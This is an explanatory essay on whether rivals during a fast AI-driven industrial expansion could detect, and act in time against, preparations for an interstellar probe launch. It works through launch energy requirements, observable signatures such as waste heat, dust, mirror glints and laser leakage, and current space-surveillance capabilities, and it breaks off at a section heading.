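# Could rivals see an interstellar launch being prepared, and stop it in time?

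## What does an interstellar launch require, and why would rivals want to stop one?

An interstellar launch sends a spacecraft towards another star. The nearest stars are a little over four light years away, so a craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light (written 0.1c) would take more than forty years to get there. No craft built so far comes close to that speed, so most work on the subject is exploratory. Engineers and physicists ask what the known laws of physics allow, and then what kind of industry could pay for it.

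Advanced AI might supply that industry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast once AI and robots can build more factories and robots with little human labour. The usual measure of such growth is the doubling time, which is how long an industry takes to double its productive capacity. The paper estimates that output could double every few years or even every few months, and it treats probes to other stars as feasible soon after industry first appears off Earth.

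Several states, companies or AI systems might hold advanced AI during that growth, with none of them in control of the others. A race to the stars makes sense in this setting, which is called a multipolar AI transition. If one party starts to prepare a launch, the others rely on space surveillance (detecting, tracking and identifying objects and activity in space) to find out. What they can do then depends on their warning time, the interval between recognizing the preparations and the point of no return. The point of no return is the moment after which they can no longer stop the launch or undo its effect without unacceptable expense or harm. Warning time probably shrinks as industry grows faster.

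Hardly anyone has written on this exact problem. The physics of the launch is better understood, and it implies that the preparation needed varies enormously with what is sent. A single small probe would need the least, a limited fleet would need an early space industry, and a mass launch to everywhere at once would need far more. In each case the cargo would be a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that can use local material at its destination to build industry and more probes, so even a very small launch could matter.

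### A single small probe

The energy that a moving probe carries follows from special relativity:

E = (γ − 1)mc², with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Here m is the probe's mass, v its speed and c the speed of light. The factor γ equals 1 at rest and grows without limit as v approaches c. At 0.1c it is 1.00504. For a one-tonne probe, mc² is about 9 × 10¹⁹ joules, and multiplying that by γ − 1, or 0.00504, gives a kinetic energy of roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules.

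Launching the probe would take less than a thousandth of the energy humans use in a year. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, human energy use equals roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which works out to about 5.5 × 10²⁰ joules a year. If the launch were spread over a month at perfect efficiency, it would draw about 170 gigawatts, the output of some 170 large nuclear reactors.

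Real launchers would be less efficient. A rocket uses most of its energy to move its own fuel, so designers prefer a launch array, which is fixed machinery that accelerates the probe from outside. One option is a coilgun, a long row of electromagnets that pull the probe along a barrel. The barrel's length is (γ − 1)c² divided by the acceleration, so even a probe that could withstand 100,000 times Earth's gravity would need a barrel about 460,000 kilometres long to reach 0.1c, which is more than the distance to the Moon. A bank of lasers pushing on a reflective sail needs no barrel, but little of the light's energy is transferred to the sail while it is moving slowly. By a rough calculation, an ideal sail would turn about a tenth of the beam's energy into motion, so the month-long launch would need something like 1,800 gigawatts of laser light.

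Stopping costs more again. A probe that is to land and build something has to shed its speed at the far end, and if it does this with a rocket it must carry the fuel from the start. The standard treatment is by Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, a study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their version of the relativistic rocket equation is

Δv = c · tanh[(I/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

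where Δv is the speed to lose, m₀ the mass at launch, m₁ the mass that arrives and I the effective exhaust speed of the engine. They take I/c as 0.0843 for a fusion rocket and 0.0397 for fission. Braking from 0.1c then requires a launch mass about 3.3 times the payload with fusion, or 12.5 times with fission. The ratios explode at higher speeds: from 0.8c, a fusion probe of nearly 14 tonnes delivers 30 grams.

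There may be ways around this. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a magnetic sail, which would drag against the target galaxy's magnetic field, but they leave it out of their calculations to stay conservative. In a later talk, *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe*, Armstrong added that the arriving craft could eject its payload and slow it with an onboard gun or laser, an idea he credits to Eric Drexler.

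The payload's mass matters most here, and nobody knows what it would have to be. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams, partly by analogy with seeds (a one-gram acorn can grow into a solar-powered tree that makes more acorns). Their upper bound is 500 tonnes, from a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980. At 0.1c, a single 500-tonne craft would have kinetic energy equal to about two-fifths of the world's yearly energy use, not counting any fuel for braking. A one-kilogram craft at the same speed would have as much as a one-gigawatt power station produces in a little over five days. Whether launching one probe is a modest industrial project or an immense one therefore depends on how small engineers can make a self-copying factory.

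### A fleet from early space industry

Anyone who wanted to reach several targets, or to guard against losses on the way, would send more than one probe. A thousand one-tonne probes travelling at 0.1c have about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, roughly four-fifths of a year of present world energy use. Diverting that much power to a launch would be very hard on Earth but looks more manageable in space. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power and that launchers turn half of that into motion. At those efficiencies, about 63,000 square kilometres of collectors near Earth's orbit, a square some 250 kilometres on a side, could supply the fleet's energy in a year. The collectors would be far larger than anything now in orbit, but building them would not require dismantling a planet.

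Some starship designs also need industry in space, in their case to supply helium-3 for fuel. A fusion engine that burns deuterium and helium-3 gives off relatively little neutron radiation, but Centauri Dreams' *Infrastructure and the Interstellar Probe* describes how hard it is to get enough helium-3. Planets such as Uranus are a possible source, and the team behind Daedalus, an early fusion design, envisioned an economy spanning the solar system. Firefly, a later fusion concept meant for launch before 2100, doesn't use helium-3, because enough of it seemed unlikely to be available by then. Firefly's engine gives off more radiation as a result, so its structure is kept minimal to let the radiation escape into space.

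Asteroids may offer an easier start. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* describes how a self-replicating interstellar craft might be built from asteroid material. The timing in its title seems optimistic, since nobody has yet demonstrated a machine that makes a full copy of itself from raw rock. If such a machine existed, going from a few collectors to enough for a fleet would be a short step.

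### The full programme

*Eternity in six hours* describes an extreme case, a plan to send probes to every galaxy they could ever reach. The March 2013 preprint sets out the launch phase in full.

Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of their power drives machines that throw rock into space, at about nine megajoules per kilogram, and the rest is used for processing or lost. Factories in orbit turn half of the material into collectors, mostly thin mirrors that concentrate sunlight on an engine or a solar cell. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years for a load of rock to become a working collector in its proper orbit.

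On these figures, the first array could lift about 33 kilograms a second. Over five years, that is enough material for several hundred square kilometres of new collectors, assuming they are half a millimetre thick. These add to the power available for the next round. Power rises in five-year steps that gradually smooth into a steady exponential curve, and the planet is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the loss in the last four years. The result is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing a sizeable share of its light.

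Armstrong calls the closed loop of mining and power "the main assumption", and Mercury could not be dismantled in any reasonable time without it. He argues that if the loop works, the details hardly matter, and a real project would probably finish in fifteen years or less. He also thinks that better materials would allow much thinner mirrors, in which case a large asteroid would supply enough material.

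The swarm then powers the launchers. Armstrong and Sandberg consider four kinds of probe, which differ in how they brake. The first three each deliver a 30-gram replicator. The fourth has no braking rocket and relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it on the way to the most distant galaxies.

| Braking | Launch mass | Speed | Number of probes | Solar output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
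| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 0.5c | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 0.8c | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 0.99c | 165 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| None | 1 kg | 0.99c | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

"Eternity in Six Hours" plans to send two of the slower probes to each galaxy. At 0.99c it sends forty, because a speck of dust can destroy a probe at that speed. The six hours in the title are for the fusion case and already allow for losses in the collectors and launchers.

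Six hours, however, is how long the Sun would take to emit the required energy, not how long the launch would take. Launching 1.5 billion probes in that time would mean about 70,000 a second, and the preprint contains no design for machinery that could do it. The result also depends heavily on the replicator being tiny. With the 500-tonne version, the fusion case needs 11,400 years of solar output. Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest points, and they concede that dust inside the Milky Way might rule out a launch straight from the Sun.

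The fusion plan needs 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules of kinetic energy, about three billion times as much as the thousand-probe fleet. Some of the gap comes from the number of probes and some from their speed, since a kilogram at 0.8c carries about 130 times the kinetic energy of a kilogram at 0.1c, and at 0.99c about 1,200 times. Sending very many fast probes requires preparations on the scale of a planet, but sending one slow probe does not, so a rival watching for the dismantling of Mercury could miss a smaller launch.

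### Why rivals would care

The launch machinery alone would worry rivals. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so whoever captures even a small part of the rest has far more energy than everyone on Earth combined. That could amount to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all the others. Collectors and mass launchers are also dual-use, meaning they serve an accepted purpose, such as cheap power, as well as the one that rivals fear. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* pointed out that the technology for self-replicating industry in space would presumably work on the ground too, so the contest might end on Earth before anyone turns to space.

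The probes add a longer-term worry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that star systems appear to favour the defender, so the first to settle one could hold it against latecomers and the initial division of the stars would become permanent. Anders Sandberg makes a similar assumption in *Space races* (2018), reasoning that an owner could destroy its resources rather than surrender them, which would leave an invader with a net loss. Both arguments are theoretical, and nobody has evidence of how a war over a star system would go. But a rival could want to stop a launch without being sure that the defender would win, because a launch is hard to take back. The probe is soon far away and moving fast, and each one that arrives can become the source of many more.

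A rival that takes this seriously has a motive for launch denial, which means using force or obstruction to stop others from leaving Earth or the solar system. It might make a preventive attack early, to keep the other side from growing stronger, or a preemptive attack at the last moment, because it believes the launch is about to happen. The other obvious response is to launch first.

The economist Robin Hanson made the classic argument for such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which models colonists who land at "oases" such as stars, grow there and send out new seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. Colonists may set out with many different values, but after enough generations the ones at the front are those who did whatever kept them there. They travel at the highest average speed they can sustain and use what they gain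 to move on. Losses in flight offset growth at each stop, until on average only one seed from each oasis survives to settle another. Hanson compares this process to a wildfire burning through the easy fuel of the cosmic commons.

The selection effect needs many generations, so it does not give everyone a reason to launch at once. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that their plan reaches almost everything in one or two very long jumps, which leaves few generations for selection to act on. Coordination could also weaken the effect. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson stressed that how our descendants behave depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. His 1998 model also implies that, to the extent that the earliest colonists follow the same strategies as those at the frontier, they should not leave in earnest until growth at home begins to slow. During an industrial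 explosion, an actor that waits one more doubling time can launch about twice as much.

Waiting can also allow a side to launch a faster probe. Over ten light years, a probe at 0.11c takes nine years less than one at 0.1c, so it would arrive first even if it launched eight years later. Sandberg concludes that rational competitors might all wait until their technology matures, at which point the side with more resources sends faster probes to the same places and wins. The weaker side can foresee this, so for it, he writes, "stealthy early launching may be desirable".

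## What signals would the preparations give off?

Mining, power generation and launching all use energy, and almost all of it leaves the site as heat, in every direction, for as long as the machinery runs. Reflected sunlight, dust, exhaust and stray laser light can be much brighter than this heat, but most of these signals are brief or travel in only a few directions.

### Heat

Suppose a source radiates a power P evenly in all directions. At a distance d the power has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², so the flux F, the power that reaches each square metre, is

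F = P/(4πd²)

A plant that gives off one terawatt (10¹² watts) of heat produces a flux of about 3.6 × 10⁻¹² watts per square metre at a distance of one astronomical unit (AU). One AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. That flux is close to magnitude 10 on the bolometric scale, which counts light of every wavelength. Fainter objects have higher magnitudes, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. The faintest stars that people can see without a telescope are at about magnitude 6. At the same distance, a plant that gives off one gigawatt (10⁹ watts) of heat is at about magnitude 17.

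The P in this formula is nearly the same as the power the plant uses. A drill, a furnace or a computer turns the energy it uses into heat, and in a vacuum the only lasting way to lose heat is to radiate it. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, treats work that leaves the system, such as a radio beam, as a separate case. Even then some heat stays behind. The best possible engine turns a fraction 1 − T_c/T_h of its heat supply into work, where T_h is the temperature of the source and T_c is the temperature of the radiator. With sunlight at about 5,800 kelvin (K) and radiators at 300 K, roughly room temperature, the engine must discard at least 5% of that heat. Real equipment does much worse. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, most of the power that does not go into throwing rock ends up as heat.

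A surface at 300 K radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres (µm), in the mid-infrared. Telescopes on the ground struggle there, because the air glows at the same wavelengths. The most relevant instrument is therefore one that NASA has yet to launch, a 50-centimetre infrared space telescope called NEO Surveyor, whose purpose is to find near-Earth asteroids. Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues (2023), in *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission*, gave September 2027 as its launch date. It has two channels, at 4–5.2 µm and 6–10 µm. In the longer one it must detect sources of 110 to 280 microjanskys, depending on how much glowing dust lies in the same direction. (A jansky is 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre for each hertz of frequency.)

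To compare a plant with that limit, one has to work out how much of its flux falls at the right wavelength:

F_ν = F · πB_ν(T)/(σT⁴)

Here B_ν(T) is Planck's formula for the brightness of a warm surface at frequency ν, and σT⁴ is the total power that each square metre of the surface emits. One gigawatt at 300 K, seen from 1 AU, gives about 4,700 microjanskys at 8 µm, which is 17 to 43 times the limit. NEO Surveyor could detect such a plant on its own at distances up to between 4 and 6.5 AU. At 1 AU it could detect as little as 23 to 60 megawatts. This is consistent with the mission's main targets, which are asteroids more than 140 metres across. An asteroid 140 metres across at the Earth's distance from the Sun radiates about 21 megawatts.

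For the same total power, the radiator would emit about 2,000 times less heat at 8 µm if it ran at 100 K instead of 300 K, but it would need 81 times the area.

### Mining

A mine would probably sit on or beside an asteroid that already glows with heat from the Sun. Each square metre at 1 AU receives 1,361 watts of sunlight, the accepted value in *Irradiance Variations of the Sun and Sun-Like Stars* (2021), so a dark asteroid one kilometre across absorbs and re-radiates about a gigawatt. A one-gigawatt nuclear plant would roughly double that output. If the extra heat spread over the whole surface, the average temperature would rise from about 278 K to 331 K, and the asteroid would become nearly three times as bright at 8 µm and six times as bright at 4.6 µm. This change of colour would help observers distinguish a heated asteroid from a larger one at the original temperature, which would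 be brighter by the same factor at both wavelengths.

A ten-kilometre asteroid naturally gives off about 100 gigawatts of heat, and the same plant adds 1%. Mainzer and colleagues expect NEO Surveyor's brightness calibration to be better than 4%, which is not precise enough to detect a 1% change. An irregular asteroid's brightness also varies by more than 1% as it rotates.

Fast mining needs far more than a gigawatt. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply that breaking up and processing rock takes roughly 80 megajoules per kilogram, including losses. Taking apart the one-kilometre asteroid (about a billion tonnes) within ten years would therefore require about 270 gigawatts. The asteroid's own surface could not radiate that much heat without glowing red, so the miners would need about 590 square kilometres of radiating surface at 300 K. At one gigawatt, the heat given off would stay much closer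 to the natural background, but the job would take about 2,700 years.

Digging also throws up dust, which has far more surface than the rock it came from. A one-tonne boulder has a cross-section of about 0.6 square metres. If it were ground into grains 10 µm across, their total cross-section would be about 50,000 square metres, all of it reflecting sunlight and glowing in the infrared. An asteroid's gravity is too weak to pull most of the dust back, so a mine that let it escape might look like a comet.

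Bodies further from the Sun give off much less natural heat. A one-kilometre body at 40 AU, in the Kuiper belt of icy objects beyond Neptune, absorbs less than a megawatt of sunlight, so a one-gigawatt reactor there would outshine it more than a thousandfold. But from that distance, the reactor's signal at the Earth would be only about 3 microjanskys at 8 µm, some 40 to 95 times too faint for NEO Surveyor to detect.

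Visible light might be easier to detect at that distance, if the site had lamps. Loeb and Turner (2011), in *Detection Technique for Artificially-Illuminated Objects in the Outer Solar System and Beyond*, estimated that a city as bright as Tokyo would have a magnitude of about 16 from 1 AU, 24 from 30 AU and 26 from 100 AU. An eight-metre telescope would need about 1 second, 500 seconds and 1,800 seconds to record it clearly at those distances. They proposed distinguishing a lit object from one that only reflects sunlight by tracking how its brightness changes with its distance D. Reflected sunlight falls off as D⁻⁴ because it weakens on the way to the object and again on the way back, while lamplight makes only the return trip and falls off as D⁻². The same method can distinguish a reactor's heat from that of absorbed sunlight.

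The test has turned out to be hard to run. Eldadi and Loeb (2026), in *A Framework for Applying the Loeb–Turner α-Slope Test to Archival Photometry*, tried it on existing observations of 913 objects beyond Neptune. It failed even for Pluto, which certainly shines by reflected sunlight, because none of the 22 usable data sets, each from one observatory and one filter, clearly gave the right slope. Among the other objects, 24 data sets seemed to show something self-luminous, but all of them came from the two Pan-STARRS telescopes in Hawaii, so the cause is probably calibration. Eldadi and Loeb expect the Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey to settle the question for hundreds of objects, but in an industrial explosion, industry could double many times in ten years. Robots also may not need lamps, and Loeb and Turner point out that lit spaces could be underground.

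A quicker way to find self-luminous objects near the Earth is to search the Earth's shadow, where sunlight cannot reach them and anything bright must be making its own light. Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*. They found some uncatalogued events, which they treat as a reason to search more widely. The shadow covers only a small part of near-Earth space at any moment.

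### Energy capture

A solar-powered plant adds no heat to the solar system. Its collectors absorb sunlight that would otherwise have gone past, and the plant eventually radiates nearly all of that energy as heat. From a distance it looks like a dark body with the same area as its collectors. At the one-third efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, one gigawatt of useful power at 1 AU takes 2.2 square kilometres of collectors. These absorb three gigawatts and would look, in the infrared, much like a dark asteroid 1.7 kilometres across. Panels laid flat on an existing asteroid would hardly change the total heat it radiates.

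The first square kilometre of panels on Mercury could not realistically be detected by its heat, because the planet absorbs about 19 million times as much sunlight. Collectors in orbit would give off as much heat as Mercury once their combined area equalled that of the planet's disc, about 19 million square kilometres. Reaching that area from the first square kilometre would take about 24 doublings. The NEO Surveyor telescope would not detect any of this, because it points no closer than 45 degrees to the Sun, and Mercury never appears more than 28 degrees from the Sun as seen from Earth.

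A thousand-probe fleet would need 63,000 square kilometres of collectors, while the solar panels now orbiting the Earth cover very roughly 0.1 square kilometres, by Wright's estimate. Gathered in one place, the collectors would give off about 70 terawatts of heat and look like a dark asteroid 280 kilometres across. The largest natural near-Earth asteroid is less than 40 kilometres across. At 1 AU, the collectors' signal would be about a million times stronger than the faintest signal NEO Surveyor could detect.

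The same collectors would be far harder to find if they were scattered evenly around the Sun, because the inner solar system is already full of warm dust. This zodiacal dust radiates about 3.1 × 10¹⁹ watts, or 8 × 10⁻⁸ of the Sun's output, according to an estimate cited in *How long-lived grains dominate the shape of the Zodiacal Cloud* (2024). *Exozodiacal clouds* (2017) gives the dust an average temperature of about 270 K, close to that of ordinary machinery. The collectors would add about two parts in a million to the dust's glow, far less than the uncertainty in the total. For example, *Cometary Origin of the Zodiacal Cloud and Carbonaceous Micrometeorites* (2009) puts the inner cloud's luminosity at about 2.5 times an earlier figure.

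Single collectors could still stand out against the dust. At 1 AU, the smallest collector NEO Surveyor could detect would be roughly 150 to 235 metres across. Smaller ones would be too faint to detect individually, but any that appear within about 2,200 kilometres of each other would fall on the same pixel, where their heat adds up.

Mirrors and flat panels also reflect sunlight directly. Lacki (2019), in *A Shiny New Method for SETI*, worked out how bright such glints would be. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, the field that has produced most of this literature.) A flat mirror sends sunlight into a narrow cone, as wide as the Sun looks from the mirror, and an observer inside the cone receives

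F = ρL☉A/(4π²R☉²d²)

where ρ is the mirror's reflectivity, A its area as the observer sees it, d its distance, and L☉ and R☉ the Sun's output and radius. At the Earth's distance from the Sun this is about 45,000 times as bright as a matt surface of the same size and reflectivity. A perfect mirror of only 10 square metres, seen from 1 AU, would outshine the heat of a one-gigawatt plant, and one of a square kilometre would be visible to the naked eye.

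A randomly tilted mirror has only about a one in 370,000 chance of pointing its cone of reflected sunlight at the Earth. The glint lasts about 13 hours, or breaks up into short flashes if the mirror spins. Lacki's estimates imply that astronomers could expect to catch one in several years of Pan-STARRS images only if hundreds to tens of thousands of 10-square-metre mirrors were drifting through a volume the size of the Earth's orbit. The mirrors of a Dyson swarm would aim their light at an engine, so they would probably lose little of it as stray glints.

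A big enough swarm would dim the Sun. If its collectors were spread evenly over a sphere at Mercury's distance, sunlight at the Earth would fall by the fraction of the sphere they covered. Armstrong and Sandberg give the sphere's area as 4.21 × 10²² square metres. The swarm would give off as much heat as the zodiacal dust once its collectors covered about 3.4 billion square kilometres, almost 24 doublings before it was complete.

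Measurable dimming comes much later. NASA's *TSIS TIM Level 3 Total Solar Irradiance 24-Hour Means* lists a repeatability of 10 parts per million a year for the sunlight monitor on the International Space Station. A swarm would block that fraction of sunlight once it covered 420 billion square kilometres, about 17 doublings before completion. According to *Magnitudes and Timescales of Total Solar Irradiance Variability* (2016), the Sun's own output varies by about 0.1% over days to weeks and over the solar cycle. A swarm would match this with about 10 doublings left. The practical threshold probably lies between the two, because a steady decline looks different from the changes caused by sunspots. Detecting that decline would depend on a very stable instrument. In a June 2026 talk, *Updates (Including Two ‘Final’ Final Updates) to Total Irradiance Monitor Data*, Kopp reported better accuracy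 and stability for three monitors of this type, of which only the one on the space station still operates.

Opaque collectors would add infrared light of their own without reddening the sunlight that gets past them. At Mercury's distance, they would run at about 530 K. Once they covered 0.1% of the sphere, the Sun and swarm together would be roughly a quarter brighter at 10 µm than the Sun alone. This heat would reach the Earth however the collectors were arranged, whereas a tilted ring that never crossed the Sun's face would not dim the Sun.

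### Launchers and rockets

A mass launcher heats its site and sends out a stream of cold rock. The first one on Mercury would launch 33 kilograms of rock every second, putting about 0.3 gigawatts into it. Telescopes near the Earth would have almost no chance of finding compact loads, which would have very little surface area. But if 1% of the rock crumbled into 10 µm dust, each day's launches would add dust with a total cross-section of about 1.4 square kilometres, equal to that of an asteroid more than a kilometre wide. Sunlight and orbital motion would gradually spread the dust out.

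The 460,000-kilometre coilgun for an interstellar probe would be conspicuous even when idle. Even if it were only a metre wide, it would present 460 square kilometres to the Sun, as much as an asteroid 24 kilometres across. Seen side-on from 1 AU, it would be a line about a third as long as the Moon is wide. NEO Surveyor would spread that line over about 210 pixels, and each pixel would receive as much light as it would from a three-gigawatt source, well above the detection limit. A tiny probe that could survive more than 100,000 times Earth's gravity could use a shorter coilgun.

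Firing the gun adds a burst of heat. At 50% efficiency, launching a one-tonne probe leaves as much energy in the machinery as it gives to the probe. To shed that energy as heat over a day, the machinery would have to radiate about five terawatts.

The power in a rocket's exhaust is half the thrust times the exhaust speed. The Saturn V moon rocket released about 0.1 terawatts at launch, according to *SETI via Leakage from Light Sails in Exoplanetary Systems* (Guillochon and Loeb, 2015). If all of this power had come out as light, the rocket would have appeared at magnitude 12 from 1 AU away, but much of it went into the motion of the gas, and the first stage burned for less than three minutes.

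Freighters in space would give off weaker signals but burn for longer. A 1,000-tonne ship that accelerates at a hundredth of Earth's gravity with an exhaust speed of 30 kilometres a second would put about 1.5 gigawatts into its exhaust and need 14 hours to change its speed by five kilometres a second. If a reactor powers the engine, its radiators would probably shed at least another 1.5 gigawatts as heat, so during the burn the ship would be about as easy to detect as a small power plant. NEO Surveyor could easily miss the burn, since it returns to each part of its survey area only after about two weeks, according to *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023). The ship's new orbit would remain as evidence, and Loeb and Turner suggest looking for departures from natural orbits as a sign of propulsion.

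### Laser launch arrays

Power beams may be the most observable leakage from an advanced civilisation, according to *Power Beaming Leakage Radiation as a SETI Observable* (2016). Guillochon and Loeb worked through the example of a one-tonne craft riding a microwave beam from Earth to Mars. Accelerating it at Earth's gravity takes about 1.5 terawatts at 68 gigahertz. About a tenth of the beam misses the sail. This leakage covers only a trillionth of the sky, but within that patch radio telescopes could detect it from 100 parsecs (326 light years) away. The beam runs for about three hours and swings across the sky as it follows the craft, so it points in any one direction for only seconds.

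The beam for an interstellar launch would point at nearly the same spot among the stars throughout the launch, which might last a month. A rival in the solar system but outside the beam's narrow path would not directly receive any of the light that leaked past the sail. Guillochon and Loeb concede that a fixed beam would be hard to detect, and *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) adds that a beam matched perfectly to its sail would not leak at all. Interplanetary dust would not reveal the beam either, because it intercepts only about a ten-millionth of the sunlight that passes through it. The same share of a 1.8-terawatt beam, enough to launch a one-tonne probe, is about 180 kilowatts.

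The sail would be easier to spot. A perfectly flat sail would reflect the beam back in a narrow cone, but wrinkles would scatter some of the light. If 1% of the beam spread evenly in all directions, the sail would shine at about magnitude 14 as seen from 1 AU away, in a single pure colour that no natural source nearby would match.

Rivals would not need the same luck to detect the array itself. If its lasers turn half of their electricity into light, the other half, 1.8 terawatts, is given off as heat for as long as the array fires. That heat radiates in every direction and is about 30,000 times NEO Surveyor's detection limit at 1 AU. The telescope would also detect any test at a useful fraction of full power, provided the test was still running when it scanned that part of the sky.

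### How the signals compare with telescope limits

The powers and signal strengths here are rough calculations, except for the city's brightness, which comes from Loeb and Turner. The calculations assume that heat is radiated at about 300 K and that the source is in the telescope's field of view.

| Activity | Power | Distance from observer | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered mine, free-floating | 1 GW of heat | 1 AU | 17–43 times NEO Surveyor's limit |
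| Same mine on a dark 10 km asteroid | 1 GW of heat | 1 AU | Adds 1%, less than the calibration error |
| Same mine in the Kuiper belt | 1 GW of heat | 40 AU | 40–95 times too faint for NEO Surveyor |
| Lights of a large city | About 50 GW of electricity | 30 AU | 500 seconds on an 8-metre telescope |
| Flat 1 km² mirror | 1.4 GW of sunlight | 1 AU | Naked eye for about 13 hours, if aligned |
| Freighter under way | About 1.5 GW of heat | 1 AU | Above NEO Surveyor's limit for 14 hours |
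| Collectors for a 1,000-probe fleet, in one place | 70 TW of heat | 1 AU | About a million times NEO Surveyor's limit |
| Same collectors, spread around the Sun | 70 TW of heat | About 1 AU | Two millionths of the dust's glow, unless single collectors are large |
| Laser array for a one-tonne probe | 1.8 TW of heat | 1 AU | About 30,000 times NEO Surveyor's limit |
| Swarm covering 0.1% of the sky around the Sun | 4 × 10²³ W | 0.6–1.4 AU | Dims sunlight as much as natural variation does |

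Detection here means only that a telescope could record the source. Most of these signals would at first look like one more asteroid, and Mainzer and colleagues estimate that NEO Surveyor alone should find 200,000 to 300,000 new near-Earth objects. The strongest signals would stand out, because nothing natural near the Earth's orbit looks like a single point giving off 70 terawatts of heat.

### Why searches of other stars are a poor guide

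Astronomers already look for Dyson swarms around other stars, mainly by searching for stars that give off more infrared light than expected. The best-known recent candidates came from Project Hephaistos, which searched about five million stars. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, pointed the James Webb Space Telescope at two of them and found that the extra infrared came from background galaxies about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star. The older WISE telescope, which supplied the original data, blurs together objects less than about 6 to 12 arcseconds apart. *Project Hephaistos III* (2026) treats background galaxies as the leading explanation for all seven original candidates and three later ones.

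This mistake would be easy to avoid in the solar system, because anything orbiting the Sun moves against the stars from night to night and a galaxy does not. We can infer little about our own case from the searches' failure to find a swarm, because they are so insensitive. In the candidate stars, infrared made up about 7–17% of the total light. A swarm that caught 7% of the Sun's output would be less than four doublings from complete and would have about 300 billion times the collecting power of the thousand-probe fleet. The models behind such searches also generally assume a symmetrical swarm at one typical distance from its star, as Wright notes. A swarm under construction might instead be a thin ring or a few dense clumps.

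## Would rivals notice the work and understand its purpose?

An unexplained warm spot on an infrared image gives rivals little warning by itself. They have to detect the object, identify its owner and infer its purpose, and they can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next. Astronomers tracked a rocket stage for almost seven years and worked out when it would hit the Moon, while believing that the wrong country had launched it. A company can also announce a project and file its orbits with a regulator, yet leave competitors unsure of its real purpose.

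### Who is watching

Launches from the ground are hard to hide. The United States, Russia and China have satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, and a space rocket gives off the same kind of heat. Companies sell detailed pictures of launch sites and factories. But from above, a factory making solar panels for a mine looks the same as one making them for a launch array.

The US Space Force tracks objects as small as ten centimetres in low Earth orbit, according to Project Pluto's *Corrected identification of object about to hit the moon* (2022), a web page by Bill Gray, who writes software for tracking near-Earth objects. Satellite companies also publish the orbits of their own craft to help avoid collisions. The Space Force combines these orbits with its radar data and warns operators when two satellites may come too close.

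A newer radar network, the Deep Space Advanced Radar Capability (DARC), tracks objects in higher orbits. The U.S. Space Force's *New Deep Space Radar Capability Employed Early* describes three sites, shared with Britain and Australia, and says US Space Command got approval for early use in September 2025. *US Space Force's new deep space radar tracks multiple satellites* gave 2026 as the expected opening date for the first site and 2028 for the British one. The U.S. Space Force has since picked Lake Kickapoo in Texas as its preferred location for the third site. Despite its name, DARC's coverage ends at geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite takes one day to circle the Earth.

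Radar is a poor tool for detecting objects much further out than geosynchronous orbit, because the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The Moon is about ten and a half times as far away as that orbit, so the echo from the same object there would be some 12,000 times weaker. At 1 AU it would be about 300 trillion times weaker than at geosynchronous orbit.

China has its own radars, telescopes and tracking ships, and the European Union pools its member states' sensors. China publishes much less about its network than the United States does, so outsiders cannot say with confidence how far away it can detect objects.

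Cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon, was barely monitored in 2022. Gray wrote that he was the only person computing orbits for old rocket stages there, and that he did it in his spare time. SpaceNews (2022) reported that the US military worried about rivals hiding anti-satellite weapons in the region. The Air Force Research Laboratory was working on a satellite to watch it, the Cislunar Highway Patrol System. Gray thought the concern was sensible, because moonlight hides faint objects close to the Moon. He added that an even better hiding place might be the point about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth towards the Sun, where a satellite can stay with little fuel and return unobserved.

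People can do much better when they know what to look for. A Falcon 9 upper stage hit the Moon on 5 August 2026, and astronomers knew the date early enough to publish *Observational planning for the 2026 August 5 Falcon 9 Upper Stage* (2026) in July. South Korea's Danuri orbiter photographed the site 33 minutes before the impact and on seven more passes in the following hours, according to *Assessment of the 5 August 2026 Falcon 9 Upper-Stage Lunar Impact* (2026).

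Asteroid surveys do most of the monitoring beyond the Moon. Catalina in Arizona and Pan-STARRS and ATLAS in Hawaii send the positions of moving objects to the Minor Planet Center (MPC), the world's clearing house for asteroid orbits. Its archive is public, so any government or amateur can search it. Spacecraft operators, however, don't have to tell anyone where their deep-space craft are. *Astronomers just deleted an asteroid* (Astronomy, 2025) quotes the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell complaining that there is "no requirement to file some kind of public flight plan". The American Astronomical Society asked US operators in September 2024 to publish their trajectories, but it has no power to make them do so.

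### The Tesla that became an asteroid

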